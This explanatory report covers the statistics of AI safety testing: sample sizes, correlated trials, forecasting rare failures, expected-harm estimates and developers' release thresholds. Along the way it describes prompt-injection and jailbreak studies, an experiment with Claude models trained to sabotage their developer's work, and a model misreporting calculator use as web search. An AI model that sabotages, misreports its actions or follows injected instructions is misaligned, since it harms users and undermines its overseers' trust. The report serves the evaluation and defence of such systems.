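Showing that one model is safer than another takes more trials than setting an upper bound on either model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. With 520 prompts, the chance is 23%.

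### Setting the standard of proof

Kaur derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let L be the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of a needless delay, and let O be the odds, before the test, that the model is unsafe. Releasing is the better choice if the odds after the test are no higher than 1/L. Those odds equal O times the likelihood ratio, so the ratio must be no higher than:

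τ = 1/(L·O)

A company might regard an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and think its model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Then L is 100, O is 1 and τ is 0.01. If the unsafe rate is 1%, the company needs 915 clean trials, which are easy to run. It needs 9,204 if the rate is 0.1%, and 92,097 if it is 0.01%.

The weak point is O, which the test can't supply. If the company puts the odds at 1 to 10, perhaps because the previous model did well with the same safeguards, 458 trials are enough at the 1% rate. If it puts them at 1 to 100, τ rises to 1 and the rule permits release without any test. The number of trials also depends on the definition of "acceptable". If an acceptable model fails a tenth as often as an unsafe one, rather than half as often, the number falls from 915 to 509. A company that is keen to launch could get almost any answer by adjusting these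 numbers after the test, so the rule is much more useful if someone writes them down beforehand. For this reason, developers would publish L and O under Kaur's proposed reporting template.

### Related test cases

All these sample sizes are valid only if trials are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from a few templates. A model that resists one version of an attack will probably resist a close paraphrase, so the paraphrase adds little information. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), Evan Miller describes a sliding scale for groups of related questions, from counting the whole group as one observation when its results always agree to counting every question in full when the results are unrelated.

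The *design effect* places a test on this scale:

1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of trials in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. The effective sample size is the total number of trials divided by the design effect.

In the browser test of Claude Opus 5 with auto mode on, attackers made ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios and never succeeded. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below 0.23%. If the correlation between attempts at the same scenario (ρ) is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the attempts are equivalent to about 679 independent ones and the bound rises to about 0.44%. If the ten attempts at a scenario always had the same result, there would be only 129 independent observations and the bound would be 2.3%. These bounds are approximate because the rule of three assumes a whole number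 of independent trials.

A small correlation between attempts in the same group reduces the effective sample size more when the group is larger. In Opus 5's graphical interface test, attackers made 200 attempts at each of 14 scenarios, and all of the roughly 15 successes came in one scenario. That pattern implies a correlation within scenarios (ρ) of about 0.07. With 200 attempts per scenario, even this small correlation produces a design effect of about 15, so the 2,800 attempts gave about as much information as 190 independent ones. A developer would learn more about the tasks that users might set by writing new scenarios than by attacking the same 14 again.

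Repeated trials help find failures that are rare on a particular prompt. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1-8B answered each request once, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. After 10,000 answers to each, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For Olmo 3-7B, the safest model in the test, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

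Errors by the judge may explain some of this increase. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests, even if the model never failed. The judge can't have made errors at that rate for every model, because Olmo's share was only 17.9%. Still, with this many samples, the judge's accuracy matters as much as the model's behaviour.

### Whether the test would have caught an unsafe model

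A clean result may also mean that the attacker was weak. To allow for this, Kaur replaces the model's failure rates with two properties of the attack procedure: q1, the chance that it breaks an unsafe model, and q0, the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. The likelihood ratio after n unsuccessful runs becomes:

[(1 − q1)/(1 − q0)]^n

Suppose that a campaign by expert attackers would break 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a new model, that result is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11, times as likely for an unsafe model as for an acceptable one, so the odds that the model is unsafe fall ninefold. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts with no failures to provide as much evidence about an unsafe rate of 0.1%.

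A weak campaign might break 10% of unsafe models and 5% of acceptable ones. If it fails to break a model, that is very little evidence that the model is acceptable, because the campaign would fail against 90% of unsafe models and 95% of acceptable ones, a ratio of about 0.95.

An attack that breaks nearly every model also does little to distinguish unsafe models from acceptable ones. If a campaign would break 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones, five unsuccessful runs provide less evidence than one run of the expert campaign. This is why the number of hours the UK AI Security Institute needs to break a model is more informative than the fact that it succeeds.

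When an expert adjusts each prompt after reading the last reply, the whole campaign counts as one trial, even if it includes a hundred prompts. A second trial requires somebody else to start from the beginning. Counting the hundred prompts as separate trials would make the evidence look up to a hundred times as strong as it is.

To estimate q1, testers need a *positive control*, a model they already know is unsafe. If their attack can't break the control, they learn nothing when it fails to break the new model. Similarly, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers that when a trial finds no side effects, they should ask how thorough the detection methods were as well as how many patients took part. In FAR.AI's test, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro served as controls of a sort. Because the attack broke both cheaply, its failure against Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is somewhat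 informative.

Anthropic has run a positive control on its pre-release alignment audit, which checks models for bad behaviour. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two benign versions. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to review the evidence, and he identified all five correctly.

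On its own, the automated auditor would have identified only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts nearly always mentioned the sabotage, but that evidence disappeared when it averaged scores and summarised thousands of transcripts. Anthropic would not have learned this from auditing ordinary models, because nobody would have known that the auditor had missed anything.

Three out of three is a small sample and, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, could come from an audit that catches only 37% of such models. The saboteurs were also not trained to hide what they did, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the audit would work on a model that conceals its aims. Other developers could run similar checks with *AuditBench* (2026), a public set of 56 models planted with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour.

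### Adaptive attackers and real users

A positive control shows whether an attack works on known weaknesses, but real attackers will look for new ones. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In the original tests, which often used fixed collections of known attacks, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero. Against attackers who adapted to each defence, the rates exceeded 90% for most of them. Two defences that let through as little as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks failed against these adaptive attackers more than 95% of the time.

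A larger benchmark would not have revealed the problem. If a defence stops every attack of the kinds in a collection, testing it on a million more attacks of the same kinds will lower the upper bound on the failure rate but give the same false impression. Chouldechova and colleagues note more generally that confidence intervals account for random variation in the sample but not for systematic errors in what a test measures.

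Nasr and colleagues tested each defence separately and gave the attackers plenty of computing power, so their figures don't predict how often attackers would beat a product with several layers of protection. Their result is a strong reason to doubt a failure rate of zero from a fixed set of attacks, but a much weaker reason to doubt the zero that Anthropic reported for Opus 5 in the browser, because professional attackers had tried to adapt their attacks to that system and still failed.

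Ordinary use can also differ from a test. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with about 9,000 real user messages and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the messages. She points out that the comparison covers only ordinary use, and that the test prompts could still be close to what real attackers send. There is no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Models may also detect that they are being tested and behave differently.

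OpenAI has tried to make its tests more like ordinary use by running new models on old conversations. It takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes identifying information, deletes the previous model's reply and has the new model write one instead. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this method to predict the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, then compared the predictions with the actual rates after release. They finalised the predictions before looking at those rates, but they had updated the method after the model's release.

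OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports how well a simulation predicted changes in misbehaviour across several releases. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For the categories of forbidden content, such as sexual material, it was correct 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts, which covers only those categories. The predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

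The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was much less accurate. It was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Overall, the GPT-5.4 predictions were also no more accurate than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. The method is most useful when a new model behaves differently from the old one, which is when a company most needs a warning.

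The project covered about 1.3 million conversations, so Kaur's limit of 100,000 trials looks low for automated tests. But OpenAI says the method can't measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages, and recommends it as a complement to adversarial testing. Past conversations are also unlikely to include attacks invented later.

### Forecasting failures too rare to test for

A failure rate of one in 200,000 would still produce thousands of failures in a service that answers billions of messages. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, by Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), tries to predict rare failures from much smaller tests. It replaces the yes-or-no result of each trial with a measure of how close the model came to failing.

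They estimate, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. This may be tiny but is rarely zero. They then convert each probability into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, suggests that the highest scores should follow a simple pattern. If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, then for high scores:

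ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

Jones and colleagues fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. From a test of 1,000 prompts, they can estimate the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed, even though the test probably included no such prompt.

They tried this on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Over a wider range of test sizes, 72% of their forecasts of the worst prompt's failure probability were within a factor of ten. The forecast was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

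These figures are encouraging for such a small test, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. The average error for the worst prompt was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about 50-fold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. The experiments also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while going from a thousand test prompts to a billion real ones means extrapolating over six. All the prompts for each substance came from the same source, and the simulated attackers didn't adapt.

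Model failures on prompts from real users are harder to forecast. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied the method to real prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace such errors partly to rare kinds of input. Suppose that one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A test of a million prompts will probably contain none of these, while ten billion real prompts will contain about a hundred. If the model's scores on common prompts are a poor guide to its scores on the rare kind, no forecasting method can make up for their absence. Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to train models so that their worst failures follow the line. In two artificial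 settings this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60. They have tried it only on models of up to 8 billion parameters, and they warn that a model might learn to lower its score without becoming safer.

A newer method can estimate some rare failure rates from as few as 200 trials. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used it on twelve models to estimate how often artificially generated prompts triggered extremely long replies. The estimates varied substantially with how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a common standard for comparing models, and caution against using them to predict how often the failures would happen in real use.

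## From a failure rate to expected harm

Even a company that knew its model's failure rate exactly would still have to work out how much harm the failures would do. An argument that a low rate justifies release needs four premises:

1. The failure rate in real use will be close to the rate in the test.
2. The company knows roughly how many real attacks there will be.
3. Each successful attack does limited harm.
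4. The benefits of the feature outweigh the harm expected from all the successful attacks.

A company can estimate the expected harm with a simple formula:

expected harm = (exposures × share that are attacks × success rate × harm per success) − harm prevented or reversed

An exposure is an occasion when the feature could encounter an attack, such as a browsing session. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives a shorter version, in which the expected number of failures is the number of queries multiplied by the failure rate. The paper presents this as a first approximation that ignores adaptive attackers and correlated failures.

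In an invented example, a browser agent runs ten million sessions a day, and one in 100,000 meets an attack, which makes 100 attacks a day. If 1% of attacks succeed, there is one success a day. Each success costs the user $2,000, of which the bank recovers half on average, so the expected harm is $1,000 a day. If each session saves the user two minutes, valued at $20 an hour, the agent provides about $6.7 million in benefits a day.

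These numbers support releasing the agent unless attackers all copy one method that works 80% of the time, which they could. In that case, 80 attacks a day would succeed.

| Invented scenario | Attacks a day | Successes a day | Net loss a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of attacks work | 100 | 1 | $1,000 |
| Attackers copy a method that works 80% of the time | 100 | 80 | $80,000 |
| The same method, with ten times as many attacks | 1,000 | 800 | $800,000 |
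| The same again, with no money recovered | 1,000 | 800 | $1.6 million |

The harm in the last row is 1,600 times the harm in the first, although the company's test result is the same in both. Even in the last row, the benefits are larger than the harm. With that row's other conditions unchanged, the harm would exceed the benefits only if attacks occurred in about one session in 2,400. But 800 people a day would lose $2,000 each so that millions of others could save two minutes, and a company might reasonably reject that even though the total benefit is larger than the total harm.

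### Average and worst-case rates

A test average usually gives every scenario the same weight, but attackers concentrate on whatever works. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the success rates in each scenario, and w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares of real attacks aimed at each, the real success rate is:

w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

In the graphical interface test of Claude Opus 5 without safeguards, every successful attack came in the same one of the 14 scenarios. If real attackers aimed only at that scenario, their success rate would be 14 times the average across all 14.

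The same problem arises with individual prompts. Suppose two models each face a million different hostile prompts. Every prompt has a one-in-a-million chance of working on model A, while on model B one prompt always works and the rest never do. If attackers send each prompt once, both models should fail about once. But anyone who discovers the prompt that works on model B can reuse it and share it, and then the average no longer predicts how often the model will fail. For this reason, Jones and colleagues forecast the success rate of the worst prompt separately from the chance that at least one prompt works.

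Some evidence suggests that real attackers copy one another. Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two databases of internet-connected servers for instructions aimed at AI systems. Of the roughly 15,000 cases they confirmed, 95% used one of 54 templates. This is partly because large sites repeat their own text. One common template appeared on 1,463 pages but only two hosts, while another appeared on more than 1,000 hosts.

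The copied instructions don't work very well. Khodayari and colleagues tested 13 models on web pages that contained such instructions. Smaller models reading plain text followed them most often, up to 8% of the time, and the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1% when the models could see the page's structure. For now, copying may make the real success rate lower than the rate skilled testers achieve. If an effective method began to circulate, copying would raise the real rate above theirs.

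The programmer Simon Willison argues on his blog that a filter that catches 99% of attacks is "effectively worthless", because attackers will search for the remaining 1% and need only one success to steal private data. His argument is fair for an attacker who can keep attacking one valuable target, but too strong for one who sends the same email to everybody, because the filter would prevent about 99% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

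### The number of attacks

Safety tests don't measure how often real attacks happen, and other evidence is limited. Khodayari and colleagues crawled the web and found injected instructions on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. A session can involve many pages, so this rate isn't directly comparable to the invented figure of one session in 100,000, even though the numbers are similar. An agent that visited 20 random pages per session would encounter an injected instruction in about one session in 6,200.

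However, many of those instructions were not malicious. Thousands were attempts by websites to protect their data or detect bots. On the other hand, the researchers searched for known phrases, so they would have missed unusual wording, and their sources didn't include private email. The true share of sessions that encounter an attack could easily be ten times higher or lower than an estimate based on this crawl.

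In April 2026, Google's security blog described a similar search, which found pranks, attempts to promote businesses, attempts to keep AI agents away, and a small number of unsophisticated attempts to steal data. But malicious cases had risen by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. The security organisation OWASP still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to applications built on language models, as Coker (2026) reported in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), published the same month, describes criminals developing tools to target AI agents.

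The number of attacks depends partly on the product's success. OpenAI acknowledges that its browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it becomes more useful. If the share of sessions that are attacked grew in proportion to the number of sessions, a tenfold increase in use would bring a hundredfold increase in attacks. In that case, a company that based its estimate on a small trial would greatly underestimate the number of attacks after a full release.

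Attackers also respond to the success rate. Google expects them to weigh the costs of an attack against the rewards, so a better defence could reduce the number of attacks as well as the share that work. Halving the success rate might therefore reduce harm by more than half.

### Harm from a successful attack

Some failures in a test would do no harm in a real product. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (Palia, Gully and Brooks, 2026), a paper from Microsoft, points out that a product's access controls may block an action that a hijacked model attempts. Similarly, an agent's statement that it has issued a refund doesn't prove that any money moved. To measure harm, testers have to check what changed, such as an account balance.

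Products can also cause harm that a test of the model would miss. In one of the paper's examples, a security assistant accurately summarises the scans it ran but did not scan critical parts of the network. A test that only checked the summary's accuracy would count this as a success.

Some harms cannot be undone. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make AI agents pay in cryptocurrency. Unlike a card payment, which a bank can often reverse, a cryptocurrency payment usually comes back only if the recipient returns it. Nobody can make a leaked medical record secret again. A safeguard against these harms has to work before the agent acts, as a confirmation request does.

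For other harms, the total depends largely on how quickly the company notices and fixes the problem. If 80 attacks succeed each day, a problem fixed in three days harms 240 people, and one fixed in a month harms 2,400.

The average harm per success can also mislead. Suppose that 99 leaks cost their victims $100 each, and the hundredth reveals a company's takeover plans and costs the company $10 million. The average is about $100,000, but almost all of it comes from one leak that a test with simulated inboxes would probably not include.

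### Two meanings of 1%

A browser agent might leak one user's data in 1% of attacks, and a chatbot might give useful help in response to 1% of requests about a mass-casualty weapon. The browser agent's failures would be fairly frequent, but each would do limited harm. Its developer could count them, compensate the victims and improve the product.

If 1,000 people a year each ask the chatbot once, ten will get help. If each of those ten has a one-in-a-thousand chance of carrying out an attack that kills 10,000 people, the expected harm is 100 deaths a year. These figures are invented, and nobody has good data to replace them. The expected harm would be 0.1 deaths a year if the number of people, the chance of an attack and the death toll were all ten times lower, and 100,000 if they were all ten times higher. Experience would be little help in choosing between these estimates, because even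 with the original figures there would be no attack in about 99 years out of 100.

People who want a weapon would also be unlikely to give up after one refusal. One useful answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a 1% failure rate per request provides little protection against someone who makes hundreds of requests, unless something else, such as an account ban, stops them.

Palia and colleagues argue that finding a failure and estimating its frequency are different tasks. Adversarial testers look for failures, so finding one shows only that it can happen. To estimate how often it will happen, they also need to know who will use the product, how often users will meet the conditions that cause it, and whether the test cases are a fair sample of those conditions.

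A decision doesn't always require knowing how often a model fails. Palia and colleagues say that one verified case of a model giving someone usable help with a chemical weapon may be enough to justify new protections or restricted access. Choosing between two versions of a product, however, requires comparable measurements of both. Palia and colleagues conclude that there is no universal passing score, and that a company should state which decision it is making and what it would need to know to make it. They also propose a record for reporting this information.

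The paper is a conceptual work by practitioners, based on their experience, earlier research and twelve illustrative products. It provides no evidence that companies would make better decisions by following its advice. But the expected-harm formula implies its central point, that a failure rate is useful to a decision-maker only if some plausible value of it would change the decision. For example, if one successful attack could kill thousands of people, a company should strengthen its protections whether the rate is 1% or 0.1%.

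One failure doesn't always justify refusing to release a model. The UK AI Security Institute found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested, so a company that treated every such failure as disqualifying could hardly release any capable model. A company also has to consider how much effort the failure took and what the attacker gained.

### The costs of caution

In the invented browser example, delaying release by a month would also cost users about $200 million in lost time. If the company spent that month reducing the attack success rate from 1% to 0.5%, it would prevent $500 of losses a day and need more than 1,000 years to make up for the delay. Under the conditions in the last row of the table, the same reduction would prevent $800,000 of losses a day and make up for the delay in about eight months. The value of waiting depends much more on how bad real attacks could become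 than on the measured 1%.

Strict limits can also drive users to less safe products. Suppose the company halves the success rate of attacks on its agent to 0.5%, but does so by making the agent ask for permission so often that a fifth of its users switch to a rival. Attacks on the rival's agent succeed 10% of the time. Of the original 100 attacks a day, 80 still target the company's agent and cause 0.4 successes on average, while the other 20 target the rival's and cause two. Successful attacks therefore rise from 1 to 2.4 a day. Real models differ by nearly this much, with rates in the public competition ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%.

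If every company uses this argument to make allowances for how recklessly it expects its rivals to behave, they may all end up behaving recklessly, as Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) warn in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. The argument is also weaker for help with weapons, at least when a company has the most capable model, because a would-be attacker who can't use that model may not find equally good help elsewhere.

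### Risk thresholds

Some industries set limits on harm directly. Koessler and colleagues define a *risk threshold* as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that an organisation will accept. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries require companies to keep reducing a risk that falls between two such limits until the cost of further reductions would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Critics say that this rule is vague, encourages harmful risk aversion and stifles innovation.

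Regulators sometimes go beyond expected harm and are especially strict about large disasters. The Dutch nuclear industry limits the yearly probability of an accident that kills 10 × N people to:

10⁻⁵ / N²

The maximum allowed probability is therefore one in 100,000 per year for an accident that kills 10 people, and one in a billion per year for one that kills 1,000. Each tenfold increase in deaths lowers the limit by a factor of 100, whereas a rule based on expected deaths alone would lower it by a factor of 10. By the Dutch standard, the gap between the browser agent and the weapons chatbot is even wider than the gap between their expected harms.

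Anyone who sets a risk threshold has to weigh the benefits against the harms, decide how much the cost of reducing the risk should count, and allow for uncertainty in all of these estimates. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger safety margin for severe or irreversible harm. They also want companies to set thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever risk the tests found is acceptable. However, a company committed to a threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates of risk.

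Koessler and colleagues recommend that risk thresholds inform release decisions but not determine them, because estimates of AI risk are so unreliable. They say companies should, for now, rely mainly on capability thresholds and use risk thresholds to help set those. Kaur's decision rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on someone's estimate of how much worse an unsafe release would be than a delay.

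*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies still rely mainly on capability thresholds. They often leave out the safety margin that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for, which should allow for weaknesses in the tests and for people who get around the safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for setting its risk tolerance, because its policy used terms such as "severe harm" and "acceptable" without defining them. The evaluation recommends stating the maximum acceptable risk, ideally as a probability and an amount of damage. A company would still need a way to compare its test results with that limit, and Ziosi and colleagues list how to use partial evidence about a model's resistance to attacks as an open problem.

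### Safety cases for misuse

A *safety case* is a developer's reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model lacks the skills to help with serious harm, while in a control case, the developer argues that safeguards will stop people from using such skills. A model without dangerous skills could therefore fail 20% of jailbreak tests and still be safer than a highly capable model that fails 0.1%.

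Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through a control case for a hypothetical developer. They use the time it takes to get around the safeguards rather than a pass rate. Red-team members try to get answers to a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each person takes to get each answer. The developer doesn't ban the testers' accounts, but adds the time they would have lost to bans, based on a separate test.

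The developer then estimates the yearly risk:

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of serious attempts to cause harm each year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after someone has invested time t, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to invest. The integral is the average chance of success across all attempts.

Safeguards reduce the risk by making attempts take longer. If a project would take 10 weeks with an unprotected model, and getting around the safeguards adds 8, someone needs 18 weeks to have the same chance of success, and some people will give up before then.

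Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 20 attempts a year and that each successful one does $1 billion in damage. If 1% of attempts would succeed without the AI model, the expected damage is $200 million a year. If 5% would succeed with an unprotected model and 1.5% with a protected one, the expected damage rises to $1 billion and $300 million a year, respectively. Releasing the protected model therefore adds $100 million a year in expected damage, and the developer compares this increase with its risk threshold.

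This method can show that a model provides little protection even if it refuses 99% of harmful requests. In 2025, experts at the UK AI Security Institute needed about seven hours to break some models' safeguards. If a novice took ten times as long, that would add less than two working weeks to a project that might last for months.

The protection can also disappear suddenly if someone publishes a universal jailbreak. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and commits to fixing the safeguards or restricting access within a month of finding that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold. In a simulation with example figures, the risk took three months to reach the threshold after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be far too slow if the jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and Clymer and colleagues leave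 that problem unsolved.

Experts estimate the number of attempts and the damage, and the risk is proportional to both. If they overestimate each by a factor of ten, the result will be 100 times too high. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. A developer can choose pessimistic figures to be safe, but Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies needlessly.

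The safety engineers Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI safety cases concentrate on the decision to deploy a finished system. They argue that aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout development, not merely because test planes didn't crash. They mainly criticise an earlier framework by Clymer and others. The 2025 example partly meets their objection because its developer keeps testing after release, but it still begins with a finished model and doesn't consider whether the company should have trained it differently, for instance to leave out dangerous knowledge. Ziosi and colleagues make the more basic objection that a safety case can't rule out dangers nobody has thought of, so it may create a false sense of safety about the unpredictable failures that would do the most damage.

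## What release thresholds developers have written down

A developer can decide what counts as good enough evidence in a safety case either before or after seeing that evidence. A *release threshold* is a result, fixed by the developer beforehand, that a model or feature must reach before release. Most leading developers have published some kind of release criterion for dangerous capabilities, but hardly any have published one with a failure rate.

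The criteria take roughly four forms:

- A fixed number, such as answering fewer than 5% of forbidden requests.
- A comparison, usually that the new model does no worse than the last one.
- A required level of effort, such as the hours experts must spend before they find a universal jailbreak.
- A judgement by senior staff that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

The same results can pass under one form of threshold and fail under another. Suppose a new model answers 4% of forbidden requests, compared with 2% for its predecessor, but experts need ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, up from two hours. The model meets a 5% limit and an eight-hour requirement, but fails a requirement to do no worse than its predecessor on answer rate. Someone making an overall judgement could reasonably give more weight to the hours, because a person who wants help with a weapon will keep trying,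 or to the answer rate, because many more people will ask once and give up. If the company hasn't chosen a form before the test, it can choose one that its model passes.

Comparing each model with the previous one can also let standards slip unnoticed. If each model's failure rate is 1.1 times the last one's, a difference too small for most tests to detect, a rate of 1% grows to 2.6% after ten releases.

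### xAI's fixed numbers

The clearest fixed thresholds come from xAI, which develops the Grok models. Its *Risk Management Framework* (August 2025) sets two. A system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" queries about biology and chemistry from an internal benchmark that xAI built with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. It must also have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public test that compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie.

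The MASK threshold is very lenient, since a model with a dishonesty rate of 49% would pass. One possible defence is that the test deliberately puts models under pressure, so they should lie less often in ordinary use. But xAI gave no reason for setting the threshold at 50% rather than 25% or 10%.

The biology and chemistry threshold is stricter but has a serious gap, because xAI didn't say whether the restricted queries included jailbreaks. Elsewhere in the framework, xAI wrote that it continually tested its models against jailbreaks, but it gave no number for those tests. If the queries were all plainly worded, the threshold covered only how often the model helped people who didn't try to hide what they wanted, and resisting an attacker is much harder. When FAR.AI attacked Grok 4.5 in July 2026, it estimated that a reliable jailbreak would cost less than $300.

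Even without jailbreaks, a 5% answer rate gives little protection against a user who keeps trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who asks a question in 20 different ways has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.95^20). After 45 attempts, the chance is 90%.

Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because successes tend to cluster on particular queries. xAI's threshold doesn't distinguish a model that always answers the same 5% of queries from one that answers every query 5% of the time, although the two would need quite different fixes.

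xAI also didn't say how many queries the benchmark contained, or how confident it had to be that the true rate was below 5%. Suppose there were 200 queries and the model answered eight. The measured rate would be 4%, a pass, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%. To be 95% confident that the true rate was below 5%, xAI would have had to require no more than four answers out of 200.

The benchmark included both harmless and restricted queries, but the threshold did not limit how many harmless queries a model could refuse, so a model that refused every query would have passed.

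Finally, xAI left itself a way to release a model that missed a threshold. It wrote that the expected benefits of some releases might outweigh "the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with dangerous hacking skills that it might give to trusted defenders. That use is sensible, but xAI didn't restrict the exception to trusted users.

A crude public threshold is still useful. A model that readily answered half of the restricted queries would clearly fail it, and an auditor with access to the benchmark could check whether xAI had met it. Outsiders can also criticise a number more precisely than a promise to reduce risk sufficiently. For example, they can work out what 5% means for a person who tries 20 times and argue for 1% instead.

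Publishing a threshold also makes it obvious when a company abandons it. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document in December, repeated both thresholds, along with a plan to add more. The next version, xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), took effect on 30 June. It contains neither threshold nor any other failure rate, and it no longer mentions MASK.

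Under the June framework, xAI reviews the "risk tiers" for each danger, adds "appropriate safety margins" and decides whether to accept the risk that remains. The final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI still mentions checking "whether a threshold has been reached" but doesn't give the thresholds.

Two consecutive sentences about accepting residual risk in xAI's document are identical to sentences in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which came out a month earlier. One of them refers to the risk tiers. OpenAI's document defines those tiers in several pages of tables, but xAI's has no section that defines any.

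xAI may have had good reasons for dropping the numbers. The new framework covers manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and a limit on biology and chemistry queries would be a poor summary of all that. xAI may also still use the old limits internally. But readers could previously name a test result that should stop a Grok release, and now they can't.

### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

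OpenAI uses numbers to define severe harm and one dangerous capability, but relies on judgement to decide whether safeguards are adequate. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It defines one "Critical" capability partly as the ability to produce a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. But when a model reaches the lower "High" level in biology or hacking, OpenAI will release it only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

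OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends what level of protection is enough, and the company's leadership decides, with oversight from a board committee. Under the framework's section on marginal risk, OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. The level of protection required therefore depends partly on the safeguards of the least careful rival.

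The 2025 framework had no safeguard standard for the Critical level, so OpenAI instead promised to halt development at that level until it had written one. This promise became relevant in August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that its upcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company considered the framework a poor fit for the systems it was now building and was rewriting it. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and described the stronger safeguards the model would need.

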